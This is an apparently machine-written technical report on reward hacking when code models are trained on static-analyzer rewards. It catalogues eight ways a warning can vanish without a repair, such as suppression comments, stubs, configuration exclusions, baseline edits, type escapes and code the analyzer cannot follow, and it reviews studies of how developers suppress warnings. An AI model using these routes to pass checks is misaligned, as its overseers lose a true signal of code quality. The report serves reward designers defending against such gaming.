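# Reward hacking through warning suppression when code models are trained on analyzer feedback

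## Background: analyzers, warnings and training by reward

A static analyzer is a program that inspects source code without running it and issues a warning for each possible fault it finds. Static analyzers include linters, which look for careless or risky constructions, and type checkers, which test whether each operation suits the type of value it receives. Examples are Pylint and mypy for Python, PMD and Infer for Java, and ESLint for JavaScript. Many teams run an analyzer every time they build their software, so that they see the warning before a user runs into the fault.

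Researchers now also use analyzers to train code-writing language models, rewarding a model when its code gets a clean report. Clean reports are convenient to reward because the check is automatic and takes little compute. But a warning disappears whether someone repairs the code or instructs the analyzer not to report it.

### One function in three versions

The function below comes from *Kinds of types*, a page in the documentation for the type checker mypy. It takes a whole number or `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, and returns the number plus one.

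```python
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    return x + 1
```

The annotation `int | None` lets a caller pass `None`, but Python cannot add 1 to `None`, so `my_inc(None)` stops the program with an error. mypy detects this without running the code and prints a warning labeled `operator`, because `x` may be `None` in the addition on line 2. To fix the fault, a programmer adds a check for `None`.

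```python
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    if x is None:
        return 0
    return x + 1
```

Mypy infers that `x` can only be a whole number after the check, so the warning goes away. Whether 0 is the right answer for a missing value depends on the purpose of the function, which mypy cannot determine. A real fix has to remove the fault and preserve the intended behavior, which takes more thought than writing the third version.

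```python
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    return x + 1  # type: ignore[operator]
```

Python ignores everything after the `#`, so this function runs exactly as the first one does, and `my_inc(None)` still crashes. But the comment tells mypy to silence errors of the named kind on that line, as mypy's *Error codes* explains. The second and third versions therefore produce the same report, with no warnings. Neither a person who has only the report nor a training algorithm that computes its reward from it can distinguish the repaired function from the broken one.

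A comment of this sort is a suppression. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, give warnings and suppressions the same form, a triple of file, line and kind:

- warning *w* = (*f*, *l*, *k*): the file and line of the reported fault, and the kind of fault;
- suppression *s* = (*f*, *l*, *k*): the file and line of the comment, and the kind of warning it hides.

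If the function is in a file named `inc.py`, the warning is (`inc.py`, 2, `operator`) and the suppression in the third version is the same triple. In the simplest case, a suppression hides a warning when all three entries match. Many suppressions are broader. One at the head of a file, class or function can hide every warning of its kind inside, and a bare `# type: ignore`, with no kind in brackets, hides every mypy error on its line. The definition covers only instructions in the source code. Configuration rules, stored lists of old warnings and types that switch off checking also make warnings disappear, but a script can't count them by searching for suppression comments.

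### Why analyzers offer an off switch

A false positive is a warning about a fault that is not there. Analyzers produce them because they have to reason about every possible run of a program from its text, which does not always show whether a fault can occur. In an example from *Kinds of types*, an object's file path starts as `None`, the method `initialize` sets it, and the method `read` opens the file. If the program always calls `initialize` first, the path is never `None` when `read` uses it, but mypy cannot determine the order of the calls and still reports a possible `None`.

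In that case the programmer can add a line asserting that the path exists. Sometimes there is nothing sensible to add. mypy's *Common issues and solutions* describes a program that imports a module written in C, for which mypy has no type information. The import works when the program runs, but mypy reports that the module does not exist. The documentation offers a `# type: ignore` comment as a remedy. Some warnings may also be wrong because the check itself is limited. According to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*, this is true of the check on metaclasses (classes that build other classes), which may yield false positives.

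Developers need a way to suppress false warnings, which would otherwise return with every build and make the true ones hard to find. Hu and colleagues found that false positives were the most common reason for suppression among the developers they studied. An automated tool can also use suppression legitimately. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents a system in which a language model works through the warnings on Java code. One component decides whether a warning is true, and another then repairs the code if it is or suppresses the warning if it is not. The prompt encourages the model to use a comment on the single line, because an annotation on a whole class might also hide warnings in code added later.

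The same suppression comment can be a correct answer or an evasion, depending on whether the fault is real, and the comment alone isn't enough to tell which. Penalizing every suppression during training will therefore penalize some correct answers too.

### Training a code model by reward

A language model writes a program one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program:

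π(program | prompt) = p(token₁ | prompt) × p(token₂ | prompt, token₁) × …

Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in a loop, without needing examples of correct programs. The policy receives a programming task and samples several programs, and a checker gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another task.

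The usual checker for code is a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An analyzer reward is the part of the reward that comes from an analyzer's report, and designers have computed it in several ways. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide Pylint's overall score, which runs from 0 to 10, by ten. They use the same Pylint version and rules throughout training, which keeps the standard constant but does not by itself disable suppression comments inside a program. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers the reward of a program that passes its tests but triggers serious findings from Bandit, a security analyzer for Python.

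Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, use an all-or-nothing version. A program earns a quality reward of 1 if the analyzer finds no fault and 0 otherwise, and training combines this with the share of unit tests passed:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a program that fails to run gets a reward of −1 instead. Yao and colleagues use mypy as the analyzer for maintainability and built their own for security. They accepted lower precision in the security analyzer to catch more faults, which tends to bring more false positives into the reward.

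Suppose that α is one half, mypy obeys suppression comments, as it does by default, and the unit tests pass only whole numbers to `my_inc`. Under such a formula, the first version of the function scores 0 for quality and 1 for tests, or 0.5 in all. The repaired and suppressed versions both score 1. The tests distinguish these two only if they exercise the fault. For example, the suppressed version would fail a test that passes `None` and expects 0, and would then score lower than the repaired version.

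Two algorithms for turning scores into updates recur in this field. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ouyang and colleagues use. As Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) describe it in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the policy produces a group of outputs for one task and the reward function scores each output independently. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average and makes the above-average outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues use groups of eight for models that write from left to right. Suppose such a group is scored on quality alone, and five samples leave `my_inc` as it was, two add the `None` check and one adds the comment. The three clean samples score 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.375 and each clean sample gets the same upward push of 0.625 before any rescaling.

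Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Yao and colleagues chose, compares each program's reward with an estimate of what the policy would normally earn. It also clips the update, so once an output's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20 percent, moving it further in that round doesn't improve the training objective. GRPO uses the same clipping. Both algorithms use a program's score and its probability, but no information about how the program earned the score.

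Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard form, in which training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that distance. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing into strange output that happens to score well, but it offers much less protection against a short comment that the starting model already writes occasionally. If, for example, the starting model suppresses a warning in one program out of a hundred and training raises this to every program, the divergence is at least the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. At β = 0.01, the value Ouyang and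 colleagues use, the penalty is roughly 0.05, while a clean report can earn a reward of 1. A larger β would penalize suppression more, but it would also slow the learning of real fixes, because the penalty measures only distance. Ouyang and colleagues also update the reference toward the current policy every 64 steps, so the penalty on a habit the model picks up early shrinks over time.

### Reward hacking

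Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means earning reward in a way that misses the reward's purpose. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward, which stands in for it during training. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that score high on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. This is possible because a proxy compresses many properties into one number, so quite different behaviors receive the same score, as with the second and third versions of `my_inc`.

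The familiar examples of reward hacking come from unit tests. A model that has to make a failing test pass can correct the program or weaken the test. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes a written policy that prohibits coding agents from weakening tests by deleting or narrowing assertions (the lines that compare results with right answers), commenting out checks, or adding an early return before an assertion that would fail. A model can also hack tests without changing them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looks for tasks whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution; training on such a task rewards the wrong behavior.

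Suppressing a warning is like commenting out a check in a test file, but it is harder to prevent. A trainer can lock the test files because the model has no legitimate reason to edit them. The analyzer, however, reads suppression comments from the file the model has to write, and these comments are a documented feature with legitimate uses.

A suppression comment may not do enough harm to count as reward hacking under a stricter definition. Wang and colleagues cite this definition from Skalse and colleagues, and it requires that optimizing the proxy lower performance on the true objective. The suppressed `my_inc` behaves no worse than the original when it runs, but it no longer produces the warning that would have led the next reader to the fault. If the true objective includes maintainable code, losing the warning is enough to meet even the strict definition. If the objective is only how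 the program runs, the comment still earns reward for no improvement, which defeats the purpose of training on warnings.

### Measurement and inference

No experiment published by early December 2026 seems to have trained a model on an analyzer reward and counted the suppression comments it wrote. Hu and colleagues counted suppressions in code that people wrote. Yao and colleagues observed that a model rewarded for code quality alone learned to produce empty programs or bare comments, which shows that training can teach a model to get a clean report without writing useful code. Ouyang and colleagues trained models on Pylint scores, but they evaluated the models by the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt and did not report how many suppression comments the models wrote.

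The claim that a model trained this way will learn to suppress warnings is therefore an inference from related cases, namely human habits, the hacking of unit tests, and the behavior of coding agents told to clear warnings. Predictions about how often it will happen, or which form of suppression a model will favor, deserve less confidence. The analyzers' behavior is more certain, since their documentation describes what each comment does and anyone can confirm it by running the tool on a three-line file.

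## The ways a warning can disappear without a repair

There are at least eight ways to get a clean report without repairing anything, and anyone who builds an analyzer reward should start by listing them. Some put the analyzer's name in the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), where a reviewer can easily see it, while others look like ordinary code. Suppression comments are probably the easiest to notice, and code that follows a rule's wording but not its purpose is probably the hardest, though much depends on whether the reviewer also reads configuration files.

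How a model can remove a warning without fixing the code depends on what it can change. A model that answers a prompt with a single program controls only that file. A coding agent can usually edit a whole repository, which often includes the analyzer's configuration. Neither can normally change the command that starts the analyzer or any rules stored on a server, unless the agent can edit the build script.

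### Suppression comments and annotations

A model needs to edit only one file to suppress a warning. The `# type: ignore[operator]` comment on `my_inc` covers a single line, but Pylint's *Messages control* describes comments that cover different amounts of code. Its examples suppress `no-member`, the warning that an object lacks an attribute the code tries to access.

```python
def total(self):
    print(self.bla)  # pylint: disable=no-member
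    # pylint: disable-next=no-member
    print(self.blop)

def report(self):
    # pylint: disable=no-member
    print(self.bla)
    print(self.blop)
```

Each comment in `total` hides one line's warnings. The comment in `report` is on its own line, so Pylint hides every `no-member` warning from there to the end of the function. A model can also write `# pylint: skip-file` at the top of a file to stop Pylint from checking any of it. Pylint still issues an information-level message, `file-ignored`, which according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* is meant to help developers find skipped files.

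mypy's whole-file comment is `# mypy: ignore-errors`. mypy gives settings written inside a source file precedence over both the configuration file and the command line. A trainer who starts mypy with strict options will therefore still get a clean report on a file that opens with this comment.

Java developers usually suppress warnings with annotations. SpotBugs, the successor to the analyzer FindBugs, supports `@SuppressFBWarnings` on a class, method or field. The annotation can include a justification, which FindBugs lists as optional. SpotBugs recognizes the annotation by the end of its name, as GeoTools' *Annotation Interface SuppressFBWarnings* explains, so any annotation ending in `SuppressFBWarnings` or `SuppressWarnings` will work if the compiler keeps it in the bytecode. A script that searches only for the official import would miss a custom annotation.

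A suppression is legitimate if the warning is false, and it does less harm if it covers only one kind of warning on one line. SonarQube, a server that collects analysis results for whole projects, has a much broader suppression comment, `//NOSONAR`. It hides every issue on its line, including any that the analyzer may raise in future, according to a copy of the SonarQube manual's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

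Some teams also require a written reason for each suppression. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* describes a tool that reports a suppression unless the top of the file has a matching entry with a justification. A human is supposed to approve each entry, but the tool works by matching text, so a model that can write the suppression comment can also write the justification.

### Removed code and stubs

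Replacing a function with a stub, which keeps the function's name and types but does none of its work, can remove a warning because an analyzer can't report a fault in code that is no longer there.

```python
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    raise NotImplementedError
```

mypy accepts this version, since a function that always raises an exception never returns a value of the wrong type. Deleting `my_inc` altogether would cause new errors wherever other code calls it, so the stub is a safer way to a clean report. Either edit takes access to one file. The empty programs that Yao and colleagues saw from a model rewarded only for quality belong to the same family.

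Deletion is also the correct repair for some warnings, such as those about unused imports and unreachable branches. It is wrong when something depended on the deleted code, and unit tests reveal that only for the behavior they exercise. Reviewers can easily spot removals in a diff, which shows the deleted lines. But a program written from scratch has no earlier version to compare with, so the reviewer has to notice that it omits something the task description asks for.

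### Exclusions in configuration

An exclusion leaves the source code as it was. In this `mypy.ini`, the project keeps strict checking and one module drops out of it.

```ini
[mypy]
strict = True

[mypy-inc]
ignore_errors = True
```

mypy now ignores all errors in `inc.py` except fatal ones. A narrower setting, `strict_optional = False`, would also clear the warning on `my_inc`, because mypy then treats `None` as compatible with every type. mypy's own manual calls that setting "evil".

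A model with access to the repository may not have to edit the existing configuration to remove warnings. In each folder, mypy looks for `mypy.ini` before `pyproject.toml`, and it never merges two configuration files. If a project keeps strict settings in `pyproject.toml`, adding a nearly empty `mypy.ini` beside it returns the whole project to mypy's defaults.

SpotBugs reads exclusions from an XML filter file. DataWave, an open-source Java project, has this entry in its filter:

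```xml
<Match>
  <Bug pattern="DM_DEFAULT_ENCODING" />
</Match>
```

In a SpotBugs exclusion filter, a `Match` element hides the warnings that meet all the conditions inside it. SpotBugs' *Filter file* explains that a `Match` that names no class applies to every class, so removing a condition widens the exclusion. DataWave's filter has an entry that turns off a text-encoding warning for the entire project. A comment beside the entry gives the large number of hits as the reason and describes two possible repairs.

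SonarQube exclusions can be set in the repository or on the server. SonarQube does not analyze files outside the folders listed in `sonar.sources`. According to SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, a team can set that list in a project file or on the scanner's command line. An agent that shortens the list in the project file removes whole folders from the report. SonarSource's *Applying advanced exclusions* describes how administrators can also turn off a rule for files matching a given path in the server's settings. Because those settings are stored on the server, changes to them never appear in a diff.

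Some exclusions are legitimate. The filter file for Apache Accumulo, a database, excludes packages of code generated by the Thrift tool and one kind of warning that a compiler bug triggers everywhere. Another filter file from the Apache Software Foundation lists false positives that the developers analyzed one by one.

Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, sorted suppressions and exclusions in Java projects by the developers' apparent reasons. Some of the silenced warnings were false positives. Others were "unactionable", meaning that they fit the rule's description but called for no change, for instance in tests or generated files. Still others were technical debt, meaning correct warnings that developers chose to ignore. Training should not reward new technical debt, but an exclusion looks the same in the configuration file whatever the reason for it.

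### Entries in a baseline

A baseline lets a team adopt an analyzer without first clearing thousands of old warnings. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) and its manual page, *Bulk Suppressions*, describe the tool's version as follows.

1. The team sets a rule to "error" in the configuration and runs `eslint --fix --suppress-all`.
2. ESLint repairs the violations it can repair automatically and counts the rest, by file and by rule.
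3. It writes the counts to `eslint-suppressions.json` in the project's root folder, and the team commits that file to the repository.
4. On later runs, ESLint compares the violations it finds with the stored count. If there are no more than the count allows, it hides them. If there are more, it reports all of them, old and new.
5. If repairs bring the number below the count, ESLint reports an error about unused suppressions until someone runs `eslint --prune-suppressions`.

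The file itself is short:

```json
{
  "src/file2.js": {
    "no-unused-expressions": { "count": 2 }
  }
}
```

A model with access to the repository can hide a new violation by running the first command again or by changing the 2 in the baseline to a 3. It can also hide one without editing the baseline, because ESLint counts violations but does not track their lines. If the model repairs one old violation and adds a new one of the same kind in the same source file, the report is still clean. Step 5 also affects genuine repairs, because a run that passed before the repair now ends with an error code. A reward based on that code would penalize the repair unless the script prunes the baseline first.

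Whether ESLint applies the baseline also depends on how a script starts it. Until March 2026, only the command line applied the baseline. Programs that call ESLint through its programming interface can now apply it too, by setting `applySuppressions: true` (ESLint, 2026).

PVS-Studio, an analyzer for C, C++, C# and Java, matches individual warnings instead of counts. On Linux a developer runs the analysis and passes the report to `pvs-studio-analyzer suppress`, which adds its warnings to a file named `suppress_file.suppress.json`. Later runs leave out any warning that agrees with a stored entry in six fields, which PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) lists:

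- hash codes (short fingerprints) of the flagged line, the line before it and the line after it;
- the file name;
- the diagnostic code;
- the text of the message, with each run of digits replaced by an underscore.

The line number is deliberately left off the list because it changes after the slightest edit elsewhere in the file, as PVS-Studio's *Why We Need the Suppression Mechanism for Analyzer-Generated Messages* (2014) pointed out. Without it, an old warning stays hidden when its code moves up or down, but comes back when someone edits the flagged line or either neighbor. If a model makes a harmless change next to an old fault, the warning will return as new, and the model may lose reward. A warning on a copy of the same three lines elsewhere in the file should match the stored entry and stay hidden.

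SonarQube keeps a similar record on its server. Users with the right permission can mark an issue as a false positive or as accepted, which means they will fix it later. According to SonarSource's *Managing issues*, SonarQube leaves accepted issues out of its quality reports and ratings. Developers can also set either status in code with `sonar-resolve`, according to SonarSource's *Editing issues*. A model that can write only source files could therefore use this route too.

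The age of a warning is a fairly good test of whether its baseline entry is legitimate. Baselines are meant for warnings that existed before the change, so an entry for a warning the change introduced needs the same justification as a suppression comment. But reviewers can't easily see a warning's age in the diff. They tend to skim machine-written files, and they can learn very little about the code from a higher count or a new row of hash codes.

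### Files that the analyzer skips

Many teams don't want warnings about code that a program generated, since nobody edits it by hand. One of the settings in SonarQube ignores any file whose text matches a pattern, and SonarSource's example is the pattern `@Generated\(".*"\)`. If a project has that rule, a model needs access to only one file:

```java
@Generated("com.example.generated")
public class Billing {
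    // code the model wrote itself
}
```

SonarQube can ignore a whole file or skip blocks between two marker comments. If the closing marker is missing, it skips everything to the end of the file. Some projects recognize generated code by its file name. The documentation of Checkstyle, a style checker for Java, has an example filter that drops reports on files with "Generated" in their names. With that filter, a model would only have to choose the right file name to avoid warnings.

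mypy has a route of this type that doesn't touch the flagged file. A stub file, with the ending `.pyi`, lists the types of a module's functions without their bodies, and developers write one when a module's own code can't supply the types.

```python
# inc.pyi
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int: ...
```

If `inc.pyi` exists beside `inc.py`, mypy reads the stub and ignores the implementation. A model can add this stub only if it can create files in the repository. The diff then shows a new file of accurate type declarations, which many reviewers would welcome.

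A "generated" marker is accurate if a generator produced the file and would produce it again. Checking this requires finding the generator and running it.

### Type escapes

A type escape works inside one file and looks like a normal annotation. Either of these versions of `my_inc` passes mypy's default checks.

```python
from typing import Any, cast

def my_inc(x: Any) -> int:
    return x + 1

def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
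    return cast(int, x) + 1
```

`Any` makes mypy allow every operation on a value. `cast` makes it treat `x` as an integer, but as mypy's *Type narrowing* warns, this isn't checked at runtime. Both versions still crash on `None`. Removing all of a function's annotations can look like cleanup in a diff, but it also hides the warning, because mypy doesn't check the bodies of unannotated functions by default.

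`Any` also spreads, because calling an `Any` value or reading one of its attributes usually produces another `Any`, and mypy lets that value be assigned to a variable of any type. In an example from mypy's *Dynamically typed code*, a string ends up in a variable that mypy still treats as an integer. One `Any` in a diff can therefore silence warnings in functions that the diff doesn't show.

Sometimes no better type exists, as with an object that creates its attributes while the program runs. A cast is also reasonable when the programmer can establish a type that mypy can't infer. An example in mypy's manual is a function that searches a list for its first string. The search guarantees that the result is a string, but mypy can't infer this, so the function uses a cast. But the cast in `my_inc` is false, because the signature allows `None`. Programmers who are unsure can use an assertion instead,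 which also satisfies mypy but stops the program at that line if the claim is wrong.

TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, has its own `any`. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted 2.16 additions of `any` per agent pull request, compared with 0.24 per human pull request.

### Code that the analysis cannot follow

An analyzer sees only what it can work out from the text, and a small rewrite can put a fault beyond its reach.

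```python
def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    return getattr(x, "__add__")(1)
```

`getattr` looks up an attribute by name while the program runs. mypy doesn't resolve the string `"__add__"`, so it gives the result the type `Any` and reports nothing. The function still adds 1 to a number and crashes on `None`. An analyzer that searches for dangerous functions by name may also miss them if the code fetches them through a string.

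Code can also persuade mypy that the faulty line never runs:

```python
from typing import TYPE_CHECKING

def my_inc(x: int | None) -> int:
    if TYPE_CHECKING:
        return 0
    return x + 1
```

mypy takes `TYPE_CHECKING` to be true, concludes that the function always returns 0, and skips the last line as unreachable. Python sets the same name to false, so the last line is the one that runs. Programmers normally use the name to import modules that only the type checker needs.

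A warning can also disappear by accident. The mypy documentation gives the example of asserting that an attribute declared as a string is `None`. Because the declared type rules that out, mypy treats the code after the assertion as unreachable and doesn't check it. A wrong annotation combined with a plausible assertion could therefore leave a whole block unchecked.

A model can make any of these rewrites with access to a single file. Dynamic calls are legitimate when a name is known only at runtime, such as when a program loads plug-ins chosen by the user. With a fixed name, as in `my_inc`, the dynamic call does the same thing as `x + 1`, except that it also removes the warning. A reviewer who knows the language may find the call odd, but has no reason to connect it with the analyzer without seeing the earlier report.

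### The letter of the rule

Some rules ask for something to be present and can't judge whether it is any good.

```python
def my_inc(x: Any) -> Any:
    """Do my_inc."""
    return x + 1
```

Pylint reports functions whose docstring (the description at the top of a function) is missing or empty. A model can satisfy both checks with a docstring that only repeats the function's name, such as "Do my_inc." for a function called `my_inc`. mypy's option `disallow_untyped_defs` reports functions that lack type annotations. `Any` counts as an annotation, but mypy still doesn't check operations on values annotated that way.

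A Java example does more damage. SpotBugs warns about a class that defines its own `equals` method, for comparing objects, but no matching `hashCode`, which hash tables use to decide where to store them. This method removes the warning:

```java
@Override
public int hashCode() { return 1; }
```

A `hashCode` method that returns the same value for every object obeys Java's requirement that equal objects have equal hash codes. But it puts every object in the same place in the hash table, so lookups can slow down as the table grows.

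A model can also remove a warning by editing a single file so that the code meets the rule's literal requirement but not its purpose, for example by adding a token docstring or a hash method that returns a constant. The analyzer still runs in full and correctly finds no violation, so changing its settings won't restore the warning, and searching for suppression keywords won't find the edit. The same code can be legitimate, since short docstrings are often fine and a constant hash code does no harm in a class that never goes into a hash table. A reviewer therefore has to know what the rule is for and judge whether the new code serves that purpose.

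| Route | Access needed | Visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression comment or annotation | One file | The comment or annotation, usually with the analyzer's name or the kind of warning |
| Removed code or stub | One file | Deleted lines; in a new program, only a missing or empty function |
| Exclusion in configuration | Repository, or build settings for rules on a command line or server | A changed or new configuration file; no trace in the diff for server rules |
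| Baseline entry | Repository; server permission for SonarQube statuses set there | A higher count or new entries in a machine-written file |
| File that the analyzer skips | One file if a matching exclusion exists; repository to add a stub file | A "generated" marker, a telling file name or a new `.pyi` file |
| Type escape | One file | `Any`, a cast or missing annotations |
| Code that the analysis cannot follow | One file | An indirect call or an odd condition |
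| Letter of the rule | One file | Added text or code that looks like compliance |

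## How human developers silence warnings

Developers silence many correct warnings. In the open-source projects where researchers have examined silenced warnings case by case, developers could have acted on a quarter to a half of them but chose not to. Code models learn from code like this, so developers' habits are a first guide to what a model might do.

There is better evidence on suppression comments and exclusions than on baselines. Researchers have counted the comments and exclusions because a script can find both by searching for text. Most of what is known about baselines comes from surveys and from a company that sold an analyzer.

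### How much developers suppress

Hu and colleagues started from 281 popular open-source Python projects and kept the 46 whose developers used Pylint. Those projects contained 6.69 million lines of code and 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines and about one for every six files.

Fourteen of the 46 projects had no suppressions, while salt had 3,200, or 43 percent of the total. Project size was only weakly correlated with the number of suppressions (0.30). For example, rasa had none in 116,615 lines, while thumbor had 255 in 18,775. Team policy probably matters more, though a project without suppression comments may silence its warnings elsewhere. Twenty-six of the projects filtered warnings in a configuration file, and Hu and colleagues did not count those filters. They also searched only for Pylint's comments, so the total leaves out mypy's `# type: ignore` and Bandit's `# nosec`. The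 figure of 1.1 suppressions per 1,000 lines is therefore a minimum.

| Kind of warning suppressed in the 46 Python projects | Suppressions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding conventions | 2,609 | 35.5% |
| Exception type too broad | 1,356 | 18.4% |
| Unused element | 1,020 | 13.9% |
| Runtime error or bug | 767 | 10.4% |
| Undefined element | 760 | 10.3% |
| Code complexity | 447 | 6.1% |
| Redundant construct | 196 | 2.7% |
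| Security vulnerability | 39 | 0.5% |
| Other | 163 | 2.2% |

Most of the convention warnings concern naming and layout, and suppressing them does little harm. `invalid-name` alone accounts for 639 suppressions. Warnings about broad exceptions are more serious, because code that catches every kind of error instead of only the ones the programmer expects can hide failures.

Hu and colleagues counted suppressions but not the warnings that Pylint raised, so the tiny share for security could mean that developers take security warnings seriously or just that Pylint rarely reports them. In Java, Liargkovas and colleagues found that security warnings made up only 4 percent of exclusions, but 15 percent of the annotations hid warnings from a category that SpotBugs calls "malicious code". This category includes classes that expose their internal data to outside code.

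### Suppressions outlast their reasons

Hu and colleagues tracked suppressions through the version histories of ten of the Python projects and found that the number generally rose. The project buildbot began with none and had 157 in its newest version. Sudden jumps usually came from a cleanup in which developers fixed some warnings and suppressed the rest. In one such cleanup, the developers of dvc added 55 suppressions in a single commit (a recorded set of changes). Some sudden drops were unrelated to repairs, as in dgl, where the count fell from 530 to 230 when developers deleted 199 files.

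When developers remove a suppression, they usually do so within a few months. Otherwise it can stay for many years. In August 2023, the project yapf still had suppressions that its developers had added in April 2015. Of 23 commits that removed suppressions, Hu and colleagues found that only five fixed the cause of the warning. In nine, the suppression disappeared as a side effect of some other change, and in eight it was already no longer hiding any warning.

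Many of the suppressions hid no warning. Pylint can list each warning it has hidden and the line of the comment that hid it, and Hu and colleagues used that list to match suppressions to warnings. In the newest versions of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873 suppressions, or 50.8 percent, matched no warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in kedro to 136 of 138 in yapf.

A suppression can become useless when a developer fixes the fault but forgets to remove the comment, or when the analyzer changes. Pylint's developers renamed the check `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`, and the ten projects still had 99 suppressions under the old name, none of which hid anything. Pylint can report useless suppressions, but only if someone turns that option on. A count of comments is therefore likely to be far from the number of warnings a team has hidden, because about half the comments hide nothing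 and one comment in the sample hid 24 warnings.

An old suppression can also hide a new warning that nobody has ever seen. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 more in all. The method undercounts because it compares only totals, so it misses a new warning that replaces an old one.

The main risk is suppressing warnings too broadly. Comments that covered a whole file caused 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up about 6 percent of the suppressions in the ten projects. Comments that covered a single line made up more than half and caused four. In one test file, a comment on line 15 originally hid three warnings about the use of a protected attribute. It later hid 56 more about a different attribute, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, different people had edited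 the file at the two points in time, so the second developer may not have known about the comment.

Six of the 59 suppressions had been useless before they began to hide warnings. One was a comment that silenced the warning for a method whose arguments differ from those in the parent class. It had no effect until a developer changed the parent class, creating a mismatch that the comment immediately hid.

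### Why developers suppress

Hu and colleagues collected reasons for 206 suppressed warnings in the Python projects. They read the commits and related discussions, inferred a reason from the code where the developers had given none, and wrote to developers, 11 of whom replied. They also studied 46 Java and JavaScript projects by university students, who had to run a set of analyzers, fix the warnings they could and justify the rest in writing. The researchers counted any warning the students left in place as suppressed, whether or not the students had written a suppression comment.

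| Reason | Python projects | Student projects |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 63 (31%) | 95 (38%) |
| Misleading message | 12 (6%) | 19 (8%) |
| Unsuitable configuration | 0 | 97 (38%) |
| Correct warning in third-party code | 9 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Developer's decision | 100 (49%) | 23 (9%) |
| Unknown | 22 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 253 |

The student total is higher than the 240 warnings studied because some warnings had more than one reason.

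False positives are the most common reason for suppressing a warning only when the two groups are combined. In the Python projects, developers most often understood the warning, agreed with it and decided not to change the code. Of those 100 decisions, 73 concerned coding conventions. One developer, for example, kept the function name `getvalue` because it matched the name in an external library. In another 26, developers thought a fix would take too much work for too little benefit, such as documenting 21 methods that seemed clear enough already.

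The student figures are much weaker evidence about ordinary practice. The students had an incentive to fix everything except "truly unuseful" warnings, so they had little reason to admit that a repair was too much trouble. A few quirks of the tools also strongly affect the figures. One parser that could not handle the JavaScript keywords `async` and `await` produced 51 of the 53 false positives in that language. The default limit on code complexity was also very strict, and a more sensible setting would have eliminated many of the 97 configuration cases.

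The Python column is the better guide, but it covers only 33 commits, and the candidates came from a search for "lint" in commit messages. Developers who mentioned the linter were probably paying more attention to it than most.

Liargkovas and colleagues examined 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or SpotBugs. Of these, 168 had at least one exclusion in a filter file, 91 had at least one suppression annotation, and 20 had both, so about five in six had neither. After splitting broad rules into the individual kinds of warning they covered, the researchers counted 8,298 entries for exclusions and 2,943 for annotations. Annotations were usually narrower than exclusions. Nearly half of the annotations applied to a single method, while exclusions most often applied to a class, and only 11 percent of exclusions covered a whole project.

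Two of the researchers then read the code behind a random sample of entries and assigned a reason to each.

| Reason | Exclusions (368) | Annotations (340) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| Technical debt, easy to fix | 53 (14%) | 96 (28%) |
| Technical debt, needs major rework | 48 (13%) | 20 (6%) |
| Unactionable, the tool's assumption does not hold | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
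| Unactionable, test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| Unactionable, outside the scope of the analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |

Technical debt of both kinds accounts for 27 percent of exclusions and 34 percent of annotations. (The published total for annotations is 101, but its two parts add up to 116, which fits the published percentage.) More than a quarter of the annotations hid a warning that the developer could have fixed without much work, which is the most worrying figure for anyone training a model. Developers seem to have chosen annotations in these cases because they take only a few seconds to write.

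### How many silenced warnings are false

Hu and colleagues found that 31 percent of silenced warnings in Python were false positives, while Liargkovas and colleagues found 4 to 5 percent in Java. Most of the difference comes from what each group counts as a false positive.

Hu and colleagues call a warning false when the analyzer's interpretation of the code is wrong, including when it doesn't account for how a particular framework works. Liargkovas and colleagues use the term only when the analyzer reports a pattern that isn't there. They call a warning unactionable if the pattern is there but doesn't matter, such as SpotBugs' warning about a missing `hashCode` method in a class that compares objects without using hash codes.

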